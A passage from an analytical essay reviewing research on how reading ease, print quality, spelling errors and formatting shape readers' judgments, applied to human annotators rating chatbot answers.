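| Normal print or low toner | 27 | Intelligence, 1 to 7 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 0.01 |

Oppenheimer reported all of these differences as significant at the 0.05 level, and said he used a one-tailed test for the font. The last column gives two-tailed p-values based on the statistics he printed (for the synonyms, the test compares all three versions). None of the first four results is clearly below 0.05, but they all point the same way, and in the first experiment the correlation between complexity and admission score (−0.24) is significant by the usual test. Four modest results in the same direction are fairly good evidence if nobody ran any other experiments. If other experiments went unpublished, we would also expect the published results to cluster around the threshold.

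The role of fluency is less certain than the effect on ratings. Oppenheimer asked readers how hard each passage was to understand, then checked whether complexity still predicted ratings with that difficulty held constant. In the first experiment, the correlation shrank from −0.24 to −0.14, which suggests that difficulty explained part of the relationship. The same analysis was inconclusive for the translations and the abstract.

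Long words may be a sign of ability. Oppenheimer cites research by Pennebaker and King, who found that students who used a higher percentage of long words in class assignments had higher SAT scores and exam grades. In lens-model terms, the cue would have positive validity, but his readers gave it negative weight. However, a student with a large vocabulary chooses long words where they fit. Oppenheimer's readers may have been right to mark down text in which a thesaurus rule had inserted them everywhere. He also warns that Stanford students were able to understand the hard versions and made the effort. An expert might find jargon easier to read than a plain paraphrase, or suspect that an author who avoids it is from outside the field.

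### What readers blame for the difficulty

The low-toner result in the table contradicts the simple rule that hard-to-read text lowers ratings. Readers of faint, streaky pages rated the author a full point more intelligent than readers of normal print did, and were more willing to admit the applicant. Oppenheimer argues that readers attributed the difficulty to the obvious printing problem, discounted it, and overcorrected in trying to be fair.

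In 1998, psychologists at the University of Michigan found that the effect of difficult recall on people's judgments of their memory depends on what they attribute the difficulty to. They asked undergraduates to recall either 4 or 12 events from childhood, and then whether there were large parts of their childhood that they could not remember. Among those who had recalled 4 events, 19% said yes, compared with 46% of those who had recalled 12, even though the second group had just remembered three times as many. Recalling 12 events is harder, and the students seem to have blamed their memories for the difficulty. When the researchers told another group beforehand that most people find the task difficult, only 27% said yes after recalling 12.

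That drop from 46% to 27% is the evidence for attribution, and it is weaker than the main result. It was significant when the researchers compared only the yes and no answers, but not when they counted "unsure" together with "no". Another prediction was that students who heard that most people find the task easy would blame their memories even more, but 44% of them said yes, about the same as with no information.

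If the finding carries over to rating, asking annotators to list ten faults in an answer could make the answer look better to them than asking for two. An annotator who struggles to find a fifth fault because she doesn't know pension law might conclude instead that the answer has few faults.

The font experiment is also hard to explain by attribution. Oppenheimer printed the instructions and rating scales in the same ornate font as the essay so that readers would not think the applicant had chosen it, and five readers he interviewed afterwards attributed the font to the experimenter. Yet the font lowered ratings of the applicant, whereas low toner raised them, even though readers could have known in both cases that the applicant was not responsible. Oppenheimer's explanation is that the source of difficulty must be obvious enough for readers to discount it, and that how obvious it must be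 varies with time pressure and motivation. This is plausible, but unless researchers define in advance what counts as obvious, the theory is compatible with a fall in ratings, a rise or no change. Some researchers have also proposed that hard-to-read print makes people think harder, which would affect ratings through a different mechanism.

An annotator who stumbles over a sentence in a chatbot's answer can blame the writing, the subject or her own tiredness at the end of a shift, but usually not something like a bad printer. A spelling mistake would interrupt her too, but it is also direct evidence about the writer.

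### Contrast with other texts, and learning to distrust ease

People seem to notice ease mainly when it changes. Wänke and Hansen (2015) review research on relative fluency, meaning how easy something is to process compared with the other things a person is processing. A statement in clear print may feel easier after several in faint print than after several in clear print. The truth effect shows some sign of depending on comparison too. Ye and colleagues estimated it at 0.38 when the same people rated both repeated and new statements, and at 0.17 when separate groups rated each kind. However, only five estimates came from separate groups, and the difference was not significant. Aktepe and Heck tested the idea more directly in their colour experiments by switching from a run of low-contrast statements to a high-contrast one, and found no effect of the switch.

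If relative fluency matters, its effect should show up in preference votes, because a rater reads one answer right after the other. The same answer could seem smooth next to a tangled one and ordinary next to a clear one. Raters who score answers one at a time would have less to compare each answer with.

People can also learn to treat ease of reading as a sign that a statement is false. Christian Unkelbach proposed in *Reversing the Truth Effect* (2007) that people use fluency to judge truth because experience has taught them that the two go together. If so, different experience should change how they use it. He tested this with a learning phase in which he controlled the correlation between fluency and truth. When easy statements had tended to be false, participants afterwards judged easy statements less true. In a further experiment, participants who had learned this from statements made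 easy to read by colour contrast also applied it to statements that were easy because they had seen them before.

Later work found less transfer. *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition* (2016) also found that people could learn to link ease with falsehood, but this was harder to teach with repetition than with colour contrast. Contrary to Unkelbach's result, people who had learned it from colour contrast did not apply it to repeated statements. Annotators who find mistakes in smooth chatbot prose might grow wary of such prose in general, or they might learn to distrust only one kind of smoothness, such as a confident opening sentence, and go on trusting claims that merely sound familiar. They can learn only if someone tells them which answers were wrong, and they seldom find this out when they rate answers that they cannot check.

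### When a long answer is also hard to read

A long, intricate answer sets fluency against length. If the annotator follows the rule that length implies strength, the answer that fills a screen and a half gains by it. If its exceptions and subordinate clauses keep sending her back to the start of the sentence, it should lose. A simple formula for the change in her rating, $\Delta R$, shows what the outcome depends on:

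$$\Delta R = b_L\,\Delta L - b_D\,(1-q)\,\Delta D$$

Here $\Delta L$ is the extra length in hundreds of words, $\Delta D$ is the extra difficulty she feels on a seven-point scale, $b_L$ and $b_D$ are the weights she gives them, and $q$ is the share of the difficulty that she blames on something other than the writing. Suppose that every 100 extra words add 2 points to her rating, that each point of difficulty she blames on the writing subtracts 3, and that the longer answer has 400 more words and feels 3 points harder. If she blames the writing for all of the difficulty, she rates the longer answer 1 point lower than the shorter one (8 − 9). If she blames half of it on tax law, she rates the longer answer 3.5 points higher (8 − 4.5). If she overcorrects, as the readers of the faint pages seem to have done, $q$ exceeds 1 and the difficulty raises her rating.

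Pension tax has a reputation for being complicated, so $q$ could well be high for her question. It would probably be lower for a question about how to boil an egg, which doesn't need an intricate answer. Some readers may also believe that difficult writing comes from clever people, and for them $b_D$ would be negative. Oppenheimer thought his results might reverse if researchers could get readers to think this way.

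Long answers also have an advantage because annotators can see an answer's length before reading it, but feel its difficulty only if they read it. An annotator who skims would reward the length and escape most of the difficulty, while one who reads closely would feel all of it. Paying annotators to read more carefully might therefore lower the ratings of intricate answers even if it didn't help them find the errors.

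Length and ease of reading need not conflict, because a chatbot can write a long answer in short, plain sentences. Such an answer would benefit from both, and researchers studying votes could attribute to its length an advantage that partly came from its ease. To separate the two, they would have to write the same claims in short and long versions, each in both plain and intricate prose, and also ask raters how hard each version was to read. Readability scores allow a rougher check on existing chatbot votes, but they typically count things like word and sentence length, so they don't reflect that a tax lawyer may easily read a text that her client finds hard.

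## Whether hard-to-read print makes readers think harder

Difficult sentences might help the annotator if they made her stop and check what they say. In 2007, Adam Alter, Daniel Oppenheimer and two colleagues argued more generally that people often go with the first answer that comes to mind, but think more carefully when a task feels difficult. On their account, even a faint font could have this effect, because readers would mistake the trouble of making out the words for trouble with the problem.

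If hard-to-read print, which psychologists call disfluent, makes readers think harder, people should make fewer errors on problems printed that way. Raters might also depend less on surface features. In one of the four experiments in the 2007 paper, people who read a persuasive message in hard-to-read print relied less on peripheral cues.

### The Cognitive Reflection Test

The best-known evidence comes from the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), three short maths problems that Shane Frederick published in 2005. Each has a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly. In the version that Mata, Ferreira and Sherman (2013) discuss, a bat and a ball together cost 110 cents, and the bat costs 100 cents more than the ball. The quick answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost 110 cents and the two together 120. If the ball costs $x$, then $x + (x + 100) = 110$, so $x = 5$. Anyone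 who can do the addition can catch the mistake if something prompts them to check.

Alter and colleagues gave the test to 40 Princeton students. Half read it in black print and solved an average of 1.90 of the three problems, while the other half read it in smaller, pale grey italics and solved 2.45. At least three bestsellers repeated the result, including Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. In *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (2015), Meyer, Frederick and colleagues pooled it with 16 replication attempts, 13 of them their own. The pooled columns below include the original 40 students.

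| Problem | Tempting answer | Correct answer | Original, easy print | Original, hard print | Pooled, easy print | Pooled, hard print |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the ball | 10 cents | 5 cents | 80% | 75% | 42% | 41% |
| 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes; time for 100 machines to make 100 | 100 minutes | 5 minutes | 20% | 80% | 45% | 46% |
| Lily pads double daily and cover a lake in 48 days; time to cover half | 24 days | 47 days | 90% | 90% | 55% | 55% |
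| Average number solved | | | 1.90 | 2.45 | 1.43 | 1.42 |

The entire original difference came from the widgets problem, which 4 of 20 students solved in easy print and 16 of 20 in hard print. In a separate sample of 300 Princeton students, half solved it. Meyer and colleagues therefore suspect that the easy-print group did badly by chance, and calculate that the result would have been far from significant (*p* = 0.36) if that group had performed like other Princeton students. However, both groups were equally far from half, so the hard-print group must also have been unusually lucky if this explanation is right. The later studies are much better evidence against the claim than this recalculation.

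### Seventeen studies of the same test

Those studies bring the total to 7,367 people. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of hard print runs from 0.06 fewer problems solved to 0.05 more. About 70% of the participants came from a single online study, in which both groups averaged 1.37 problems solved, but an analysis that weighted every study equally found no effect either. Only the original study found a significant advantage for hard print. The results varied no more between studies than would be expected by chance, so there is little reason to look for special circumstances in which hard print helps.

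Alter, Oppenheimer and Epley replied in 2013, after the first failed replications, that hard print may help only people who are able enough to benefit from more thought. The objection is sensible, since checking doesn't help someone who can't solve the problem. To test it, Meyer and colleagues told 5,325 participants, after they had finished, that 10 cents, 100 minutes and 24 days were all wrong, and let them try again. The 2,145 people who then got all three right clearly had the ability, but on their first attempt they had averaged 2.46 correct answers in easy print and 2.45 in hard print.

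Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich (2021), in *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems*, tested a narrower objection, that including people with poor numeracy had hidden the effect. Hard print did not help their 310 participants, whatever their numeracy, and it did not help with trick questions that involve no maths. In a second experiment, telling people to pay attention and reflect substantially raised the share of these verbal questions that they solved, so people did have room to improve. When Sirota and colleagues updated the pooled analysis of the maths problems, the effect size was −0.01, and the data were about 152 times as likely if hard print has no effect as if it helps.

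Readers did find the hard font harder to read, rating its difficulty 3.7 out of 5 in the large online study, compared with 1.8 for the easy font. Across four studies that measured time, readers took 53 seconds on the test with the hard font and 50 with the easy one. If readers had mistaken hard print for a sign of a hard problem, it should have made them less confident in their answers, but Valerie Thompson and colleagues found that it did not. Another researcher found that hard print had no effect on the size of readers' pupils, which tend to widen with mental effort.

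A possible reason is that reading a problem and thinking of an answer are separate experiences. *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency* (2013), a reply to Alter and his co-authors, argues that ease of reading and ease of answering affect later thinking differently. Once a reader has made out the grey print of the bat-and-ball problem, "10 cents" may come to mind as quickly as it would in clear print.

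The other reasoning tasks offer little more support. Meyer and colleagues list five attempts to repeat Alter's finding that hard print improves judgments of whether a conclusion follows from its premises, and only one succeeded. They also tested a task themselves that resembles looking for errors in a chatbot's answer. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people say two, although the Ark was Noah's. Song and Schwarz had reported in 2008 that hard print helps people notice the wrong name. Among 539 people waiting for fireworks in Boston, 69% said two when they read the question in easy print and 66% when they read it in hard print, a difference well within chance. This was not quite a fair test of the original finding, because Song and Schwarz had told participants to watch for faulty questions and Meyer and colleagues did not. Annotators are also supposed to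 watch for errors, so in that respect they are more like the original participants.

### Hard print and learning

A related claim is that people remember more of what they read in hard-to-read print. Diemand-Yauman, Oppenheimer and Vaughan (2011) gave people 90 seconds to learn facts about three invented species of alien. Fifteen minutes later, those who had studied the facts in large black Arial answered 72.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 86.5% for those who had studied them in a smaller, harder-to-read font. In a second study, high school classes given hard-to-read materials did better in their exams than classes given the usual materials.

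The hard fonts were also unusual, which may itself have attracted more attention. A font that works only because it is unusual would stop working if every page used it. To separate the two explanations, Rummer, Schweppe and Schwede (2015), in *Fortune is fickle*, gave students five lists of alien facts, with four in one font and one in the other. Students should remember a single hard list among four easy ones better if standing out helps, and every hard list better if difficulty helps. In three experiments, neither standing out nor difficulty had a detectable effect on memory. The first two experiments had only 63 and 58 participants, too few to rule out a small benefit.

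A 2018 meta-analysis of 25 studies with 3,135 participants found that making material hard to read or hear had almost no average effect on learning from texts. The effect was −0.01 for recall and 0.03 for transfer, the ability to apply what one has learned to new problems. Unlike the CRT results, the recall results varied more between studies than chance would explain, so hard print may help in some settings and hinder in others. The researchers examined 13 features of the studies, including prior knowledge and time allowed, but none reliably accounted for the variation.

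The same meta-analysis found that people who could set their own pace spent longer on hard-to-read material (effect size 0.52). People also expected to remember less of it (−0.43). Recall was about the same as for easy-to-read material, so the extra time had no measurable benefit.

### Framing

The best recent evidence for the original idea concerns the framing effect, in which people choose differently when the same outcomes are described as gains or as losses. In the classic scenario, people faced with a deadly disease outbreak choose between a programme with a certain outcome and a gamble with the same expected number of deaths. More people choose the certain outcome when the description counts lives saved than when it counts deaths. If hard-to-read print makes readers think harder, it should shrink this difference.

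Korn, Ries and colleagues (2017), in *A hard-to-read font reduces the framing effect in a large sample*, found no reliable change in the framing effect in a laboratory study of 158 people or an online study of 271. A third, preregistered study had 732 participants. In easy print, 68% chose the certain outcome when the description counted lives saved and 36% when it counted deaths, a gap of 32 percentage points. In hard print, the gap was 20 points (62% and 42%).

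That is a large reduction, but the evidence for it is weak. The result was significant (*p* = 0.044) on a one-sided test, which tests only for a reduction. Korn and colleagues had committed to that test in advance, so it was legitimate, but a two-sided test would have given a *p* of about 0.09. A Bayesian comparison in the same paper favours, by about 6 to 1, the model in which font does not change the framing effect.

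A smaller gap could also come from readers giving up rather than thinking harder. Suppose that three in eight readers of the hard print had picked at random, while the rest chose as readers of the easy print did. The shares would then have been about 61% and 41%, almost exactly what Korn and colleagues found. Three in eight is a lot of people to give up on a short scenario, so this probably doesn't fully explain the result, but we can't tell careless readers from careful ones by the percentages alone.

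### Judging differently without thinking harder

Ease of reading can affect judgment even if hard-to-read print does not make readers think harder, so the CRT replications do not rule out such an effect. Suppose a reader sees 100 true and 100 false statements. In clear print, she accepts 70 of the true ones and 50 of the false ones, so she judges 120 of the 200 correctly. In faint print, she accepts 60 and 40, and again judges 120 correctly. The faint print has made the statements seem less true to her, but she is no better at telling which ones are true. If it had made her think harder, she might have accepted 70 true statements and only 30 false ones, and judged 140 correctly.

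CRT studies measure how often people are right, whereas experiments on fluency and truth measure how readily they accept a statement. Finding no change in accuracy therefore doesn't refute a change in acceptance. Schwarz et al. also list two separate effects of felt ease, which can serve as information for a judgment and can influence which processing strategy a person chooses. The learning studies found an effect on judgment but not on performance, since hard-to-read texts made people expect to remember less but didn't change their actual recall.

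The claim that ease makes statements seem truer needs its own evidence, which is strong for repetition and weak for print contrast. Thompson's finding that people trust their answers to a puzzle just as much when the print is bad counts slightly against the claim, because it suggests that people do not always treat difficulty of reading as information about what they are judging.

### Making AI answers harder to read

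These experiments give little reason to expect that annotators would catch more errors if chatbot answers were shown in faint grey type. They would probably work more slowly. They might also trust the answers less, whether or not the answers were correct. In a preference vote between two equally faint answers, much of that loss of trust would cancel out.

Faint type could even increase reliance on cues. Mohsenin and Munz (2025), in *Disfluency Increases Reliance on Heuristic Cues in Consumer Choice*, a conference paper, reported six preregistered experiments in which people chose between a product with better features and one with only a better cue, such as a well-known brand. In the largest experiment, 1,807 people chose a coffee grinder that they had a chance of winning. When the descriptions were easy to read, 54.2% chose the better-known brand, and when they were hard to read, 64.4% did.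 Alter and colleagues had reported the opposite for persuasive messages. In another experiment, warning people that the font would be hard to read weakened the effect, which suggests that people who weren't warned took the difficulty of reading as a sign that the choice itself was hard.

The effect also depended on the question. When people were asked which of two toasters they would buy, hard-to-read print raised the share choosing the recommended one from 19.9% to 40.4%. When they were asked which had the better specifications, the share rose from 9.9% to 15.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Mohsenin and Munz suggest that people settle for a "good enough" option when there is no correct answer, and do so more readily when reading is hard.

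Findings about how people judge a toaster may not apply to how they judge a paragraph about pension tax. Also, a brand name is easier to make out in bad print than a list of features, so some participants may not have read the features. Mohsenin and Munz partly addressed this second problem by showing, in several of the experiments, that the pattern held among people who could recall the product details. The problem would be at least as serious for a chatbot's answer, because an annotator could still see its length and headings even if the type were too faint to read comfortably.

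Changing the question looks more promising than changing the font. When the print was hard to read, asking about specifications instead of preference cut the recommended toaster's share by 24.5 percentage points. Keeping the preference question but switching to easy print cut it by 20.5 points. By analogy, annotators might rely less on appearance if they were asked which answer is more accurate. An instruction to reflect, which helped Sirota's participants, would also be easy to add.

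Both measures depend on the annotator being able to work out the right answer once she tries. Even in the CRT, where the arithmetic is simple, about 60% of the people who learned that the tempting answers were wrong still failed to solve all three problems. The pension question also takes legal knowledge that the annotator lacks.

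## Spelling and grammar errors and the perceived competence of the writer

The annotator needs no legal knowledge to notice that an answer misspells "residence" or confuses "its" with "it's". Such an error could lower her opinion of the answer in two ways. It may interrupt her reading, and she may rate the text lower because it was harder to read. She may also infer that a writer who didn't check the spelling may not have checked the tax rules either.

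If errors make a writer seem less competent because they interrupt reading, the most disruptive errors should do the most harm, whatever caused them. But if readers are drawing inferences about the writer, the harm should depend on what they think caused the error. A reader might forgive a typo she blames on a phone keyboard but not one she blames on carelessness.

### Planted errors in emails and news stories

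In *If You’re House Is Still Available, Send Me an Email* (Boland and Queen, 2016), 83 native English speakers read short emails answering an advertisement for a housemate. Each person read four emails without errors, four with two to four typos such as "abuot", and four with two to four wrong words that sound right, such as "your" for "you're". After each email, they rated the writer on ten seven-point items, including how intelligent, considerate and trustworthy the writer seemed. Three typos, a typical number, lowered the average rating by 0.47 points, and three wrong words lowered it by 0.22.

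Boland and Queen had expected wrong words to lower ratings more than typos. Anyone can mistype "about", but "your" for "you're" suggests that the writer doesn't know the difference. They suspect that typos lowered ratings more because readers noticed them more often, as an editing task in their earlier research had found. That explanation doesn't show which route lowered the ratings, because readers also have to notice an error to draw conclusions from it. Readers had also rated whether each email "flowed smoothly", which might have helped to separate the routes, but Boland and Queen set those answers aside because they worried that readers' opinions of the writer had influenced them.

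They were mainly interested in the reader's personality, which they measured with a standard questionnaire that scores each trait from 1 to 5. The table shows how much a one-point increase in a trait changed the effect of each additional error. Positive numbers mean that readers who scored higher on the trait were more forgiving.

| Error | Reader's trait | Change in effect on rating | 95% confidence interval |
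|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong word | Agreeableness | +0.05 | −0.01 to 0.12 |
| Wrong word | Extraversion | +0.03 | −0.03 to 0.08 |
| Typo | Extraversion | +0.07 | 0.01 to 0.13 |
| Typo | Conscientiousness | −0.08 | −0.16 to 0.00 |
| Typo | Openness | +0.04 | −0.04 to 0.12 |

All five results passed the significance test that Boland and Queen used, but three of the intervals include zero and a fourth ends at zero. They are also only the significant results from a larger set of trait and error combinations, tested on just 83 people. Boland and Queen argue that fluency cannot explain such differences, because everyone read the same emails. Fluency might still explain them if errors disrupt some people's reading more than others'.

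At the end, 81% of readers said they had noticed grammatical errors. The rest had read eight emails containing about 24 errors in total, and either noticed none of them or didn't count typos as grammatical errors.

Readers may tolerate more errors in a longer text. Alyssa Appelman and Mike Schmierbach (2018) ran four experiments with news articles, according to a summary by NewsLab. In the first, 106 students rated an article with 10 grammatical errors lower in quality than a clean version. In the second, with 166 people recruited online, the ratings did not differ significantly. The other two, with 159 and 164 people, added a version with 30 errors, and in both, errors lowered the article's perceived quality, credibility and informativeness. A few errors can have little effect in short texts too. When 100 people rated forum posts of about 100 words on multiple sclerosis, two or five typos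 made only a marginal difference to how trustworthy the posts seemed.

*Grammar and cognitive processing of news articles*, a thesis, found that errors went with high mental effort, low retention and low credibility. This is some evidence that errors interrupt reading. The thesis interprets the result as a sign of deep processing, but deep processing should improve memory, so extra effort with poorer memory looks more like distraction.

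### What readers blame for an error

Misspellings can make a writer seem less able when they suggest ignorance rather than haste. Kreiner and colleagues (2002), whose study Boland and Queen describe, planted 12 misspellings in a 210-word essay. Spellings like "sentered", which suggest that the writer doesn't know the correct spelling, lowered ratings of writing ability more than slips like "cetnered" did. If errors lowered ratings by interrupting reading, the slips would probably have had the larger effect, because "sentered" can be sounded out. The difference did not appear when the essay contained fewer errors, perhaps because a couple of mistakes are not enough to reveal a pattern.

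Vignovic and Thompson (2010) tested this more directly by varying what readers knew about the sender. Students judged a potential colleague from an email. According to the University of Michigan's *Why grammar mistakes in a short email could make some people*, many grammatical errors made the sender seem less conscientious, intelligent and trustworthy. But Morgan (2012) reports in *Attributions in Mobile Computer-Mediated Communication* that readers excused typographical errors when a cue indicated that the sender came from a foreign culture. They did not excuse an overly brief message, so the cue did not make them more lenient in general.

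The cue did not make the email easier to read, so at least part of the usual penalty must depend on what readers believe about the writer. A defender of the interruption route could reply that readers discounted the difficulty, as Oppenheimer's readers seem to have done when the printer was low on toner, but here discounting would itself involve an inference about the writer. The foreign colleague, unlike the printer, wrote the faulty sentences, and the cue gave readers a reason to think the errors were weak evidence of the colleague's intelligence or care. Interruption may still explain any penalty that remains after readers make this allowance.

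In a laboratory experiment, native English speakers worked with native Mandarin speakers on a map navigation task. The researchers independently varied whether machine translation was used and whether the English speakers believed it was. This belief significantly affected how the English speakers experienced the collaboration.

Evidence is mixed on whether readers excuse errors in emails sent from a phone. Morgan showed 239 people emails with or without a line at the bottom indicating that the sender had used a smartphone. Participants generally recognised that typing on a phone is harder, but still judged senders who made spelling errors to be less intelligent and conscientious. In another experiment, "Sent from my iPhone" reduced the effect of errors on how professional the sender seemed. Readers who don't excuse these errors may feel that a phone user could have corrected them before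 sending, whereas someone writing in a second language may not know that anything is wrong.

Mentioning a phone can even make the writer seem to have tried less. Lim and Maslowska (2022), in *Reviews via Mobile*, showed 178 people a 79-word restaurant review. Eight typos lowered the reviewer's perceived effort from 5.15 to 3.91 on a seven-point scale. The label "via mobile" made no significant difference to a review with typos, but it lowered the perceived effort from 5.45 to 4.83 when the review had none.

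Readers can also use errors to judge things other than a writer's ability or care. In six experiments, Blunden (2020) found that people infer a sender's emotions from unintentional mistakes. A typo in an angry email, for example, may make the sender seem angrier rather than less intelligent.

### When the penalty is warranted

Many jobs involve writing, so recruiters have practical reasons to care about spelling. *Without the spelling errors I would have shortlisted her…* (Martin‐Lacroux, 2017) examines the thoughts that 20 French recruiters reported as they assessed application forms with errors. A sample this small can show how recruiters reason but gives only a rough idea of how much errors reduce an applicant's chances. *Do Employers Forgive Applicants’ Bad Spelling in Résumés?* (Lacroux and Martin Lacroux, 2017) describes a larger study, in which 536 professional recruiters evaluated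 applications that differed in spelling and work experience. Spelling errors hurt an applicant's chances of being shortlisted as much as a lack of experience did. The recruiters' own spelling ability also affected their judgments.

The penalty seems to grow with the number of errors. Scimex's *Spellcheck that CV!* reports a Belgian experiment in which 445 recruiters judged fictional résumés. Compared with error-free résumés, those with the most errors were 18.5% less likely to lead to an interview, and those with fewer errors were 7.3% less likely. The recruiters also thought applicants with many errors had poorer interpersonal skills. Spelling plausibly reflects how careful someone is, but its connection to how they get on with colleagues is less clear.

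Some of these inferences may be accurate. Bleske-Rechek et al. (2019), in *Grammar Matters*, found that grammatical errors in an applicant's letter lowered ratings of the writing and of traits such as capable, hard-working and team-oriented. They propose that readers draw these conclusions because people with better grammar tend to be more conscientious and intelligent. If so, errors are a partly valid cue to a writer's traits. But the experiment measured only how errors affect readers' judgments. To find out whether readers give errors too much weight, researchers would also need to measure the traits of people who write with and without them. A misspelling is weaker evidence of carelessness when the applicant has dyslexia, for instance, and may have checked the letter repeatedly.

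Bias is clearer in the grading of school essays, because the marker can read the whole answer and usually knows the subject. Markers have tended to give lower grades to essays with untidy handwriting or planted misspellings, in some experiments even when told to grade only the content. A marker who has already judged the argument of a history essay learns little more about the student's knowledge of history from the spelling. Most of the penalty is therefore bias if the grade is for history, though teachers are supposed to assess spelling if the grade is for English.

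Preference votes fall between the two. A developer who asks which answer is better overall presumably wants raters to give good grammar some credit. That credit becomes a problem if it outweighs the penalty for a false statement about whether tax is due.

### Chatbot answers without typos

In *Style Over Substance*, first posted in 2023 and published in 2025, Minghao Wu and Alham Fikri Aji created deliberately flawed chatbot answers and had crowd workers, experts and language models compare them. Answers with factual errors did better than answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors.

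This ranking depends partly on how serious the planted flaws were, because an answer full of grammar errors might really be worse than one with a small factual error. Raters may also have preferred the false answers because they didn't know the claims were false. When Wu and Aji asked for separate scores on different aspects of each answer, including accuracy, the language models' evaluations improved, especially of factual accuracy, but the crowd workers' evaluations did not improve significantly. This would be expected if the crowd workers couldn't tell which claims were wrong.

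Wu and Aji had to introduce grammatical errors on purpose, because chatbots seldom make them unprompted. A feature that hardly varies is of almost no use for telling good answers from bad ones. Suppose that, in texts written by people, freedom from errors correlates with quality at 0.3 and length at 0.2, and that the two cues are unrelated to each other. (The numbers are invented.) The best weighted sum of the two then predicts quality with a correlation of

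$$R_e = \sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 0.36$$

If every text is free of errors, length is the only cue left and $R_e$ falls to 0.2. The highest accuracy that a rater with no other knowledge can reach therefore drops by almost half.

She may also keep the habit of trusting clean prose. This doesn't affect her choice between two equally clean chatbot answers, because both get the same undeserved credit. But it can skew her judgment when she compares a chatbot's answer with a hasty email from a pension adviser, or decides whether to act on what the chatbot told her. The adviser's two typos might count against correct advice.

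Typos may also become a sign that a person wrote the text. Kreiner, Vignovic and Thompson, and Boland and Queen all ran their experiments before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so their readers could assume that a person had typed the email. Today a reader may not be sure. Suppose that 30% of emails typed by people contain at least one typo, compared with 1% of those written by chatbots. If the reader starts with even odds, a typo should make her about 97% confident that a person wrote the email. Finding no typos should lower her confidence only from 50% to about 41%, because most emails typed by people have none either.

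A reader who values a personal reply might therefore think better of an email with a typo, although she might still think the sender careless. To test this, researchers would have to plant typos in texts of uncertain authorship and ask readers who wrote each text and how good it is. Typos would become a less reliable sign of human authorship if many people told chatbots to add them. They have no obvious use as a sign in a preference vote, where the rater already knows that chatbots wrote both answers.

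## Headings, bullet points and visual design as signs of credibility and order

The amount of formatting in chatbot answers varies a lot. *User Prompting Strategies and ChatGPT Contextual Adaptation Shape Conversational Information-Seeking Experiences* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's responses in real conversations averaged two to three headings, about seven bullet points, two numbered points and eleven pieces of bold text. Some conversations had no formatting, while responses in the most heavily formatted one averaged about 65 pieces of bold text.

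The annotator sees an answer's formatting before she reads a word, and it can raise her rating in several ways. Headings and bold type can help her find and remember the sentence that matters. A tidy layout can make the answer look professional, and a list can make its reasoning seem better organised than it is. She is right to reward formatting that helps her find and remember things, because an answer that is easier to use is to that extent better. Bold type may also help her remember a wrong tax rate, but then the fault lies in the claim. The other two effects can mislead her, because an answer can look professional and well organised even when its claims are false or its argument is bad.

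### Help with finding and remembering

Educational psychologists call headings, bold type, arrows and similar pointers "signals". Signals should save people learning from a complicated text some of the effort of picking out what matters and working out how it fits together. In 2018, Schneider, Beege and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 103 studies with 12,201 participants, which Clearinghouse Unterricht's *Gestaltung von Lernmaterial* (2018) summarises for German teachers.

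Signals improved retention, meaning how much people could recall, with an effect size of 0.53. About 70% of learners who had signals therefore did better than the average learner without them. The effect sizes were smaller for improving transfer to new problems (0.33) and reducing mental load (0.25). Headings and bold words within a text had an effect of 0.71 on retention and 0.35 on transfer, though only nine comparisons measured transfer.

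Extra study time is unlikely to be the main reason learners remembered more from material with signals. They did spend longer on it (0.30), but retention improved about as much when learners could not control the pace (0.57) as when they could (0.53). Extra time also did not improve recall in the studies of hard-to-read print.

Headings should help the annotator, who knows little about pension law. *Code for meta-analysis* (Richter, 2019) describes an analysis of signals that connect text with pictures, which found that they mainly helped people with little prior knowledge. Schneider and colleagues found that signals helped both people with little knowledge and people with more. However, signals had no detectable effect in mathematics, which Schneider and colleagues attribute to the subject being abstract and using little text. Signals might also help less with following a chain of legal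 reasoning than with memorising facts about rivers.

Signals help only if they mark the content that matters. Suppose three of the thirty sentences in an answer settle the pension question. If only those three are in bold, the annotator can read a tenth of the answer and miss nothing she needs. If eleven are in bold, including only two of those three, she reads almost four times as much and may still miss the exception that makes tax due.

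### Looking professional

People often mention appearance when they explain why they trust a website. In *How Do People Evaluate a Web Site's Credibility?* (Fogg, Soohoo and colleagues, 2002), a Stanford study that also appeared as a conference paper in 2003, 2,684 people each compared two live websites on the same subject, such as health or finance. They chose the more credible one, much like casting a preference vote, and could leave comments. Coders sorted the 2,440 comments by topic, and a comment could count under more than one.

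The "design look" of a site came up in 46.1% of the comments, more than any other topic. One man explained his choice with "Just looks more credible." The structure of the information came up in 28.5% of the comments, its focus in 25.1% and its accuracy in 14.3%. Fewer than 1% mentioned a privacy policy.

Fogg and colleagues' counts don't establish their conclusion that the average consumer paid far more attention to superficial features than to content, partly because the counts depend on how the coders drew the categories. "Design look" covered layout, typography, white space, images and colours, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have been their broadest category. They counted the focus, usefulness, accuracy and bias of the information separately. A single "content" category combining those four would have had a share between 25.1%, if the comments mentioning each overlapped as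 much as possible, and 65.8%, if they didn't overlap at all.

Even with perfect categories, how often people mention a feature would not measure how much it affects their judgment. The percentages don't distinguish positive comments from negative ones, and people may mention whatever is easiest to put into words. In Fogg's own theory, a feature's impact depends both on how likely people are to notice it and on how they judge it when they do. Suppose that each comment about design reflects a 1-point change in a site's credibility, and each comment about accuracy a 5-point change. Averaged over all the comments, design would then account for about 0.5 points and accuracy for about 0.7, although people mentioned design three times as often.

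Only 8.6% of comments in the study concerned how well a site worked, but this seems to have mattered a great deal. One entertainment site often failed to load, and it won only about 6 of its 49 comparisons.

The participants also had little reason to look closely, since they took part to earn a $5 donation for a charity. Fogg and colleagues cite the ELM and expect appearance to matter less, though still somewhat, to people with more at stake. Ability may matter too. Participants mentioned design in 54.6% of comments on finance sites and 41.8% of comments on health sites, perhaps because they found the financial information harder to assess. In a parallel study, 15 health and finance experts were much less concerned with appearance than the public was, as the ELM predicts. But 15 is a small sample, and the experts' written assessments have the same limitation as the public's comments. To measure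 the weight of design directly, researchers would have to show people the same content in randomly assigned designs.

### One argument in four bullets

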